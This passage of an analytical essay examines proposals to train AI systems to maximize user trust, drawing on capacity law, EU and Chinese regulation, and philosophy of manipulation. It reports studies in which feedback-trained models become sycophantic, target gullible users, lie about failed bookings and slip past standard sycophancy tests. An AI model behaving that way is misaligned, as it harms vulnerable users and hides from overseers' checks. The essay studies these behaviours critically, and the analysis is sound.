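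In a comment on the post, von Wendt agreed that it would be hard to combine different kinds of trust sensibly. He also wanted some self-regulation to stop the system from pursuing every possible increase, just as people usually know when they have enough. Capping the reward is one way to do this. With a cap of 3 points per indicator, accuracy averages 2.75 and dependence averages 3, so the gap nearly closes but dependence still scores higher.

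A more useful addition would be an indicator that falls when users become dependent. Suppose outside auditors check the system's answers, and their score rises by 10 points if the system becomes more accurate and falls by 8 if it stops correcting users and makes them dependent. With the audit as a fifth indicator, the average gain is 4.4 points for accuracy and 4.8 for dependence. Dependence still scores higher because its gains on the other four indicators outweigh the bad audit. Accuracy scores higher only if the designer gives the audit more weight or lets a bad audit override the other indicators. The result then depends mostly on the audit, which doesn't measure trust.

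The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, and adding another made the model worse. The A/B tests didn't reveal the problem because, like the clicks, they depended on what users liked at the time. The testers had doubts based on other evidence, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that indicators can fail at the same time, since quality ratings, both kinds of trust and the stated wish to return all rose with sycophancy. However, one conversation is too short to make anyone dependent.

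### Ratings after the outcome

Developers can make user ratings more informative by collecting them later. They could ask for a rating a week after the assistant helps someone with a quarrel, or a month after it helps with a job application. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their messages suggest that people rate an assistant lower once they have seen the damage.

Many users who regret sending a message that an assistant wrote may never come back to rate the assistant, as Sharma and colleagues point out. Suppose 100 people send such messages, and 60 are glad while 40 regret it. If half of the glad users return to rate the assistant but only a tenth of the others do, it gets 30 good ratings and 4 bad ones. Its approval appears to be 88%, although only 60% of users were glad. The developer could avoid some of this bias by choosing a random sample of users in advance and paying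 them to reply, which costs more than a rating button.

Outcomes also depend on luck. An assistant may recommend the safer of two operations to a patient who then has a rare complication. Such accidents average out over thousands of users, but the developer has to wait for the outcomes and may have replaced the model by the time the ratings arrive. If the assistant keeps talking to the user before the rating, it can explain away a bad result, much as the delivery robot's denials preserved trust after a failure. Someone other than the assistant should therefore ask for the rating.

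Some outcomes never become known. A man who doesn't apologize to a friend may never learn that the friend would have forgiven him. If an assistant convinces a woman that her neighbours are spying on her, she may be just as grateful a year later.

### Ratings by informed outsiders

An outsider can sometimes spot bad advice that pleases the user, because the advice doesn't flatter the outsider. The Reddit readers had no stake in the quarrels they judged, and they disagreed with the models about half the time. But they heard only one side of each story, and their verdicts may reflect the norms of one community, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor or lawyer would know more about some subjects, but would cost more and would need to read private conversations.

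Language models can do some of this work without anybody reading the conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a loose standard, because a rating of "mild" for a "moderate" case counts as a success. The rater was also a version of Claude, so it might have shared some of the faults it was rating.

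Developers already use models as judges in training. A preference model learns from examples which replies people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, such as requests to confirm a dubious belief, and generated 32 replies to each. They then compared replies picked at random with those the preference model scored highest in increasingly large groups. Choosing from larger groups barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model is therefore a better guide here than users' clicks, which seem to favour such replies, but training on its scores wouldn't remove the behaviour. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

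Outsiders also need the right instructions and enough authority. If OpenAI had asked its testers about sycophancy and let them stop the launch, their unease might have prevented it.

### Giving credit for justified distrust

Most trust measures lower a system's score when a user rejects its advice, even if the advice was wrong. A designer could instead measure how well users tell correct advice from wrong advice, by subtracting the share of wrong advice they follow from the share of correct advice they follow.

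Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. One user follows 95% of its correct advice and 90% of its wrong advice. Another follows 85% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong. The first user follows 94% of all advice and the second 74%, so an assistant rewarded for compliance scores higher with the first. Subtracting the share of wrong advice followed from the share of correct advice followed gives 5 points for the first user and 55 for the second, who catches more mistakes. Rewarding this difference gives the assistant a reason to admit doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

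Users also need a reason to look for mistakes, such as the payments and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. A developer could pay a panel of testers in the same way, for accepting good advice and for rejecting bad advice. The testers' willingness to follow an assistant would be better evidence of its quality than ordinary users' willingness, though partly because the testers would check its work more carefully.

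The method works only where somebody knows the right answer, and it needs enough wrong answers to measure how often users follow them. An assistant that is right 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 answers. If users follow three of those ten, the true rate at which they follow mistakes could be from roughly 10% to 60%. The developer could plant more mistakes, but that means deliberately giving people bad advice, so the testers would have to give informed consent. The assistant also shouldn't choose the mistakes, because it could score well by making absurd ones that everybody rejects while its users still believed the plausible ones.

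## Whose trust counts when users are impaired or under pressure

Paid testers have agreed to take part and are presumably sober, but other users may be drunk, feverish, fourteen years old or frightened of someone nearby. A trust objective needs a rule for these users. Kirchner and von Wendt count only the trust of clear-minded adults who are free of drugs and psychological pressure.

Their rule covers several conditions that need different treatment. Advanced dementia is lasting, whereas drunkenness usually passes by morning, and being seventeen isn't an impairment. Pressure can come from the assistant, from another person such as a controlling husband, or from circumstances such as a deadline or an illness. Courts have long decided when a person's choice should count, using tests more exact than "clear-minded".

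### Capacity for a particular decision

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity to make a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to make it at the time in question. She is unable to make it if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Failing at any one of these is enough. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing. The cause can be permanent or temporary. Coventry City Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, lists the effects of drugs and alcohol as possible causes.

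Everyone must assume that a person has the capacity to decide unless the evidence shows that she probably doesn't. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must try every feasible way of helping her do so, such as using simpler language or pictures. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity, and neither is her age or appearance.

The Act deals with decisions, and trust is an attitude, so to apply the Act a designer would have to ask whether the user can decide to rely on the assistant for the task at hand. For example, a woman in the early stages of dementia might be lucid most mornings. To rely on the assistant for a recipe, she needs to understand little more than that dinner might be spoiled. To let it move her savings, she has to weigh the chance of losing them. Her trust might therefore count for the recipe all day but for the savings only in the morning.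 The proposal's rule would require a single verdict on whether she is clear-minded, and either verdict would be wrong for part of the day.

To apply the Act's test to trust, a designer would also have to ask whether the user can learn from the assistant's failures. Under the Act, someone who can retain the relevant information only briefly may still have capacity. That is reasonable for a decision that takes ten minutes, but trust lasts longer. If the woman has forgotten by evening that the assistant gave her the wrong bus time, her trust won't fall. She may be able to decide whether to catch a bus, yet her trust isn't warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would stay the same if the assistant got worse. Many healthy users would also fail this added test, because nobody tells them about the assistant's mistakes.

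Under the Act's rule about unwise decisions, neither low trust in a good assistant nor foolishly high trust in a bad one is evidence of impairment. A developer who is proud of an assistant therefore can't conclude that anybody who distrusts it must be confused. If a user doesn't understand a warning about the assistant's limits, the duty to help requires somebody to put it more simply before concluding that she can't understand it.

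Age is the one condition that the law handles mostly with fixed lines. The Act gives nobody powers over a person under 16 on the ground that she lacks capacity, with one exception concerning property, and a person must be 18 to appoint an attorney who can decide for her later. Age is a crude test of judgement, but a system can't change a user's age by persuasion. However, if the system adds up trust over time, a fixed line would give it an incentive to win over children early, because their trust will count once they turn 18. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the trust of a twelve-year-old, which starts to count in six years, is already worth 74% as much as an adult's. Leaving children out of the objective doesn't protect them from this, so they would need a separate rule about how the system may treat them.

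### Drink, threats and undue influence

Contract law deals with people who normally have capacity but chose under bad conditions. In English law, someone who was too drunk to understand a contract can get out of it if the other party knew she was, though she can confirm it once sober. She can also get out of a contract made under duress, where an illegitimate threat left her with no reasonable alternative. Undue influence is the misuse of a relationship in which one person depends on another, as a client depends on her solicitor. If someone trusts another person and makes a deal with him that ordinary motives don't explain, a court will presume undue influence unless he can show that she acted freely, often by showing that she took independent advice.

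The last of these doctrines is awkward for a trust objective, because it treats deep trust as one of the grounds for suspicion. If a widow gives £50,000 to an adviser whom she consults about everything, a judge will want an explanation. An AI system trained to maximize trust would get its highest reward from a user who relied on it that much, and some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study already did. A designer could borrow the presumption. If a highly dependent user did something that mainly benefited the assistant or its developer, such as buying the expensive subscription or breaking with a friend who criticized the assistant, her trust would stop counting until she had discussed the decision with somebody independent.

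Whether an AI system is rewarded for a user's trust should depend on the user's condition, even if the system didn't know about it. Contract law also considers what the other party knew, because it would be unfair to take a bargain away from someone who had no idea that his customer was drunk. Copying that rule would be a mistake, because an AI system has no such claim to its reward. If the reward stopped only when the system knew a user was drunk, training would favour systems that didn't find out.

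Pressure from other people often distorts the evidence of trust more than the trust itself. If an employer orders staff to use an assistant and lets managers see their ratings, a clerk who thinks the assistant is mediocre may still use it all day and give it the highest rating. Her private opinion is as sound as anyone's, so the designer should discard the ratings and usage figures and ask her again where her manager can't see the answer.

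Deadlines are harder to classify. Contract law rarely releases people from an agreement because they were in a hurry. A woman with an hour left to file her tax return may accept the assistant's figures unchecked, though she has all four abilities and nobody has threatened her. Excluding everyone under time pressure would leave out many of the people assistants help most. Her trust can reasonably count, but her failure to check the figures is poor evidence of it, since she might have checked every line if she'd had another day.

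The case is different if the assistant creates the hurry, for example by telling the user that an offer ends in ten minutes when it doesn't. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describes "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters people's sense of time and so makes them impatient or dependent. Trust gained this way shouldn't count even if the user is an alert adult.

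### What an exclusion rule rewards

Any rule about whose trust counts gives the system a reason to influence who is counted. Suppose 90 users trust the system at 0.8 and ten trust it at 0.2, for an average of 0.74. If the rule excludes impaired users and the system gets the ten classed as impaired, the average rises to 0.80, though nobody's trust has changed. To get the same increase honestly, the system would have to raise the trust of all ten from 0.2 to 0.8.

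A summed objective removes that incentive, because leaving out the ten sceptics lowers the total from 74 to 72. But a sum rewards the opposite mistake, counting impaired people who trust too much. The next table replaces the ten sceptics with ten people in the middle of a manic episode, who trust the assistant at 0.95 while ill and would trust it at 0.6 when well.

| The ten ill users | Average trust | Total trust |
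|---|---|---|
| Left out while ill | 0.80 | 72 |
| Counted while ill | 0.815 | 81.5 |
| Recovered and counted | 0.78 | 78 |

Both objectives are highest if the system can pass off the ten ill users as healthy. If it can't, their recovery lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.78 but adds 6 points to the sum. The system therefore does better under an average if they stay ill, while a sum gives it a reason to help them recover. The proposal's choice of "total expected trust" is better here, provided that the system doesn't decide who is ill.

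Having someone other than the system decide whose trust counts isn't enough if that judge is influenced by how much users trust the system. A judge reading transcripts would tend to exclude users who rage at the assistant and accuse it of lying, because they look disturbed. The same judge would tend to keep users who thank it warmly and do whatever it suggests, though they may have stopped thinking for themselves. The judge should see as little as possible of what users think of the assistant, which is difficult when the conversations are the only evidence.

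### Training finds the susceptible few

One purpose of excluding some people's trust is to stop a system from benefiting from users who are easy to win over. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system can learn to exploit such users even when they are very rare. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and simulated its users with other models. After each round of conversations, the simulated users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the model more likely to give the kind of reply they liked and less likely to give the kind they disliked.

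At first, harmful behavior could win over every simulated user. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with their political views, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

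The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. When only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else proper advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller percentages. It also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could pick up on other differences between the groups.

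A small minority is enough because the model can adapt to each user. If it had to behave the same way with everyone, the thumbs-down from 98% of users would outweigh the approval of the other 2%. Instead, it gets the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

The proposal's exclusion rule would do little about this. A gullible adult who relies too heavily on a chatbot is still an adult, and under the *Mental Capacity Act* his credulity doesn't show that he lacks capacity. Even if a designer also excluded gullible people and identified nine in ten of them, 0.2% of users would be missed and could still reward harmful replies.

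Williams and colleagues also tried to correct the training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of its users.

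The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers concede that some settings were unrealistic, particularly the one where users enjoyed the harmful thing they had been advised to try. They reply that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the effect. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead real people in lower-stakes tasks. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the effect wasn't limited to one model.

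The GPT-4o update and the ratings of Claude both suggest that some real users reward replies that may harm them, but neither case shows that a deployed system had learned to identify those users.

### How often a detector would be wrong

Excluding impaired users requires identifying them, and serious impairments are rare in any given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, as heise online's *ChatGPT* assumes, 0.07% is still 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

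The table shows how an invented detector would do among a million users. It flags 90% of the people who have a condition and either 1% or 0.1% of the people who don't. The last row stands for a more common condition, such as having drunk too much.

| Share of users with the condition | Correct flags | False flags at 1% | Flags that are correct at 1% | Flags that are correct at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
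| 0.07% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 39% |
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 57% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% | 98% |

For psychosis or mania, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 16 unaffected people for each one who was ill. OpenAI likewise compares its task to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the unsafe conversations. The *Mental Capacity Act* requires anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity to show that this is more likely than not. A flag that is right 6% of the time falls far short of that standard. Even a correct flag would show only that the person was ill, and someone in a manic episode may still be able to judge a recipe.

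OpenAI's percentages come from a detection process with this weakness, and the company warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Expert reviewers would not settle every case either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and they would probably also disagree about the users' capacity.

False flags also add up if they are permanent. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a healthy person who has a hundred conversations in a year has a 63% chance of at least one. A system that kept every label would soon exclude most of its regular users. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a way to avoid such labels. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could switch to a better-suited model. It chose the model for each message, and the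 switch was temporary, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). This is closer to the Act's focus on a particular decision at a particular time than a lasting judgement about the person would be.

The same arithmetic makes it harder for a system to exploit susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and the system recognizes them as well as the invented detector does, wrongly picking out 1% of the others. Then 65% of the people it picks out are susceptible. If it wrongly picks out 5% of the others, the share falls to 27%. If a harmful reply gains as much reward from a susceptible person as it loses from anyone else, targeting susceptible users increases total reward in the first case but reduces it in the second. The background descriptions in Williams and colleagues' simulation made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart. Real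 conversations may be less clear, but a system that remembers its users for months can wait for better signs of who is susceptible.

### Three ways to treat excluded trust

Suppose a man in a manic episode plans to put his savings into a business he thought of last night. He trusts the assistant at 0.95, partly because it praises the plan. When well, he would trust it at 0.5. If the objective excludes him, the system gets no reward for flattering him, but it also gets no penalty if the plan ruins him. Its other rewards, such as one for longer conversations, will then determine how it treats him.

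A designer can instead give the man's trust no weight but have the assistant keep duties towards him. The assistant might have to avoid praising the plan, refuse to sell him anything expensive, and suggest that he talk to someone he knows before he signs. The *Mental Capacity Act* takes a similar approach. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. Someone who lacks the capacity to buy necessary goods must still pay a reasonable price for them, so he remains part of ordinary commerce. By analogy, the assistant should continue to answer the man's questions about train times properly.

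The preference for less restrictive measures also makes false flags easier to tolerate. With about 16 unaffected people flagged for each ill one, asking "Have you talked to anyone about this?" does little harm to the 16, while locking their accounts would do a great deal. Even mild measures can annoy people, though, and Turley's statement was a response to strong reactions from users.

The third option is to count the trust the man would have if he were well and under no pressure. Best-interests decisions under the Act work in much the same way. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, especially any he wrote down while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence him if he had capacity now. The decision-maker must also consult his carers and anyone he has named, where practicable.

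A designer could have the objective count the man's trust from before the episode, which was 0.5. The system would then gain nothing from his present enthusiasm, but it would also lose nothing by treating him badly now, because that figure is fixed. It would be better to count the trust he would have if he were well and knew how the system had behaved while he was ill. That trust might be close to zero if the system had cheered him on until the money was gone.

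Someone other than the system has to estimate that figure, because the system gains from a high estimate. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A system that judges what a user would want when well could reason the same way, which is another reason not to let it make the estimate. If the man's condition is temporary, he can answer for himself after he recovers, but nobody can check the estimate for someone with advanced dementia, and relatives may disagree about it.

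The safest general rule is therefore to give excluded trust no weight while keeping duties to the person, because this doesn't depend on an estimate that nobody can check. It also removes the reward for winning over anyone the detector has flagged. The trust a person would have when well is worth counting too if they are likely to recover and can be asked, because otherwise the system would get no credit for having looked after them.

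### The EU's ban on manipulation and exploitation

Legislators have imposed duties without trying to define whose trust counts. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. They aren't binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

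Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and deception. According to the guidelines, a practice is banned only if it meets four conditions together:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
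4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" does not excuse a developer who never meant to manipulate anyone, according to both the guidelines and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A system can itself learn to manipulate people, and one of the Commission's examples is a system that games its training on human feedback through manipulation. Incidental behaviour falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken proper precautions against likely harm.

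A commercial chatbot that had learned to encourage drug use in its most gullible users would probably meet all four conditions. Williams and colleagues' experiment wouldn't be covered, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Their booking assistant is a less certain case. It deceives people and changes what they do, but missing a weekend in New York may not count as significant harm.

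An increase in undeserved trust isn't enough on its own, because the third and fourth conditions require a distorted decision and serious harm. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) saw a similar gap in a draft of the law. They argued that the law should protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since a system could change what people want long before this had any harmful effect on what they do. The same could be true of trust, since an assistant might build up a user's dependence for a year before recommending anything that harmed her.

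Article 5(1)(b) is closer to the proposal's exclusion rule. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. A child, someone with advanced dementia or a person deep in debt could fall under it. People who are merely drunk or newly bereaved don't fit well into any of the three categories. Article 5(1)(a) may still protect them, because the guidelines say manipulative techniques often exploit situational factors that make people easier to influence.

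The draft that Franklin and colleagues examined also listed "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities. They wanted to widen this to psychological traits in general, including suggestibility, which would have described the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation quite well. The categories in the guidelines include no such traits. Franklin and colleagues also proposed that a decision is informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands how the AI system is influencing her. An adult who passes every part of the *Mental Capacity Act* test can fail this one if the assistant has lied to her.

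### China's duties to users

China has rules specifically for AI systems that people form attachments to. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Article 2 applies them to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China (City-Yuwa, 2026, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, full Japanese translation).

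The rules aim to limit harm from attachment as well as from false statements. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms. Carnegie thought much would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final definition requires continuing emotional interaction, which excludes a tool that only repairs spreadsheets. It is less clear whether the definition includes a general assistant that someone talks to about her divorce every night.

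Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, anti-addiction measures, and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the rules' requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* records that Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users' safety and respond with emergency measures.

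Protection by age is easy to administer, but it covers many pensioners who don't need it and misses a thirty-year-old in a manic episode. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese law article on how to target these rules more precisely, criticizes the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by too simple a criterion and proposes adding users' mental condition. This would bring the rules closer to the *Mental Capacity Act*, under which age alone can't establish incapacity, but providers would then need a detector, which would have the error rates described above. More mistakes would be tolerable, though, because extra protection is less serious than a finding of incapacity.

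Article 19 of the Chinese rules requires providers to offer convenient ways to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert, and providers can meet this duty without assessing the user. A system rewarded for return visits has an incentive to make leaving difficult, and the people who find it hardest to leave may be the ones a detector would miss.

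## Whether trust won by manipulation is always won by deception

A duty to provide an easy exit protects users whether or not a chatbot has told them anything false. Kirchner and von Wendt hoped that honesty would be enough protection, because drugging or pressuring people into trusting a system "would be considered a deception". If they are right, a designer needs only a rule against deceiving people, but if some manipulation deceives nobody, manipulation needs its own rule. The EU's AI Act refers to "manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but that wording doesn't settle whether manipulation can occur without deception, because legislators often use two words where one would do.

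Five invented cases can test the claim. In each, somebody ends up trusting an AI system.

- A false credential. A health assistant tells a woman that the national college of physicians has approved it. The college has done no such thing.
- Selective truths. The assistant describes ten illnesses that it recognized after a doctor had missed them. All ten stories are true, but it leaves out that it was wrong in 60 of its 400 cases.
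- Guilt at a goodbye. A man tells his companion chatbot that he is going to bed. It answers that they have talked every night this month and asks whether he is really leaving already. He stays another hour, and after a year of such evenings he trusts it more than he trusts his friends.
- A drug given openly. A care robot offers a patient a pill and explains that it will make her trust the robot whatever the robot does. The explanation is true. She believes it and takes the pill.
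- Pressure towards deserved trust. An assistant tells a man which tablets to take and is almost never wrong. He checks every answer against the leaflet, and each time it asks whether he still doesn't believe it. In the end he stops checking. He knows how good its record is, and he also knows that he gave in because he was tired of the question.

### Looking for the false belief

Definitions of deception vary, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find broad agreement on the core: a deceiver intends somebody to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. This can be put in symbols. Let B_T p mean that the user T believes the claim p, and B_S p that the system S believes it. Then S deceives T about p by doing a if

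I_S(a, B_T p) ∧ C(a, B_T p) ∧ ¬p ∧ B_S ¬p.

In words, S takes action a to make T believe p, a causes T to believe p, p is false, and S believes p is false.

The false credential fits the definition of deception if the assistant believes that the college hasn't approved it. But a language model may claim approval without any information about it, and then it doesn't believe that the claim is false. To cover such bluffing, a designer should replace B_S ¬p with the weaker condition ¬B_S p, that S doesn't believe the claim.

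Intention is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues review a definition that Ashton adapts from criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is the difficult part, because it is hard to tell what a language model expects to happen. A model might have learned only that replies containing the word "approved" earn higher ratings. It would then not intend anyone to believe anything, so on a strict reading even the false credential would not be deception. A designer can avoid this result by applying the rule to any false belief that a system's behaviour predictably causes, intended or not. This wider rule still applies only where there is some false belief p.

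A system can lead someone to believe the false claim p without ever stating it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes, and you may wrongly conclude that the flight is dangerous. The ten true stories can mislead in the same way if the woman concludes that the assistant is nearly always right, when it is right 85% of the time. A rule against false statements would miss this, so a useful honesty rule has to cover false impressions too.

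But suppose she had already read the 85% figure and still believes it, and she comes to trust the assistant anyway because the stories are vivid. It is then hard to find anything false that the stories led her to believe. They changed what she thinks about when she decides whether to trust the assistant, but not what she believes about its accuracy.

In the other three cases there is no obvious p. The man with the companion chatbot knows that they have talked every night. The patient knows what the pill does. The man with the tablets is right about the assistant's record. If Kirchner and von Wendt's claim is true, either these people are deceived in some less obvious way or nobody has manipulated them.

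### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, an influence bypasses reason if it changes what people do without any contribution from their own deliberation, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do. The pill comes close to this, but the guilt doesn't, because the man thinks about whether to stay. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but it implies that a man who dresses up for a first date is manipulating his companion, since one good suit is poor evidence of what he is usually like.

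Massimo Renzo's account avoids both problems. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The victim either fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The man with the tablets fits the second description. The assistant's record is a good reason to trust it, but he trusts it because he is tired. Renzo's account fits the pill less well, because he thinks manipulators use their victims' capacity to reason rather than switch it off.

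Trickery accounts extend deception from beliefs to other states of mind. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less to the choice. This explains what is wrong with the ten stories even when the woman knows the 85% figure. It also covers the guilt, if going to bed is nothing to feel guilty about. It explains nagging and peer pressure less well, because they don't seem to trick anybody. Noggle has since argued that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which he also counts as a mistake, although it is not a false belief.

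Pressure accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a necessary drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient need not believe anything false, since the drug really is necessary and the doctor will be upset by a refusal.

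In this example, pressure gains the doctor reliance but not trust, because the patient follows his advice without being persuaded by it. An objective that measures trust by compliance would still reward the doctor. But pressure can lead to trust over time. Once the man with the tablets has stopped checking, he trusts the assistant in Nguyen's sense.

Most writers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation among others. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) take a stricter view in *Online Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is at its core "hidden influence", which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators find and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The false credential and the selective truths fit this view, but the cases where nothing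 is hidden don't.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), he calls it careless influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he contrasts this attitude with that of a deceiver, who wants his target to believe something false. An indifferent manipulator doesn't mind whether she believes something true, something false or nothing in particular.

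The table applies the definition of deception and five accounts of manipulation to the cases. "Bypassing reason" has its literal meaning here.

| Case | Deception | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selective truths | If they leave a false impression | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
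| Guilt at a goodbye | No | No | If the guilt is excessive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drug given openly | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Pressure towards deserved trust | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Klenk's account covers every case, but it may be too broad. A trust-maximizer chooses its words for their effect on trust. Even if it tells the truth because the truth wins the most trust in the long run, it is indifferent to whether it gives people reasons. On Klenk's account, the honest trust-maximizer that Kirchner and von Wendt hoped for would therefore manipulate people even when it showed them accurate evidence. That describes its motives fairly, but people would still have received good evidence, and it would be odd to discount their trust because of the system's motives.

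Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for it. A designer can leave the definition open, because the claim about honesty is narrower. That claim is true only if every case of manipulation involves a false belief, and of these accounts, only the view that manipulation is hidden influence gives that condition much support.

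### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ, and explain the difficulties with each, but they don't give a definition either.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a diagram of causes and effects, the incentive appears as a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's state of mind. Researchers often have to work out whether such a path exists. With a trust objective they don't, because the designer has put it there:

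system's action → user's trust → reward.

The incentive is therefore present in all five cases, and would also be present if the assistant earned trust by being right. It explains why a system might learn to manipulate, but its presence doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest work. A system can also have an incentive and never act on it, or do something manipulative at random before any training.

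Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how it serves an objective. Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation would count accidents as manipulation. Including it could excuse a system that tries thousands of replies, keeps those that hold people longest, and ends up making them feel guilty without planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm. One solution it mentions is to call such a system manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent this.

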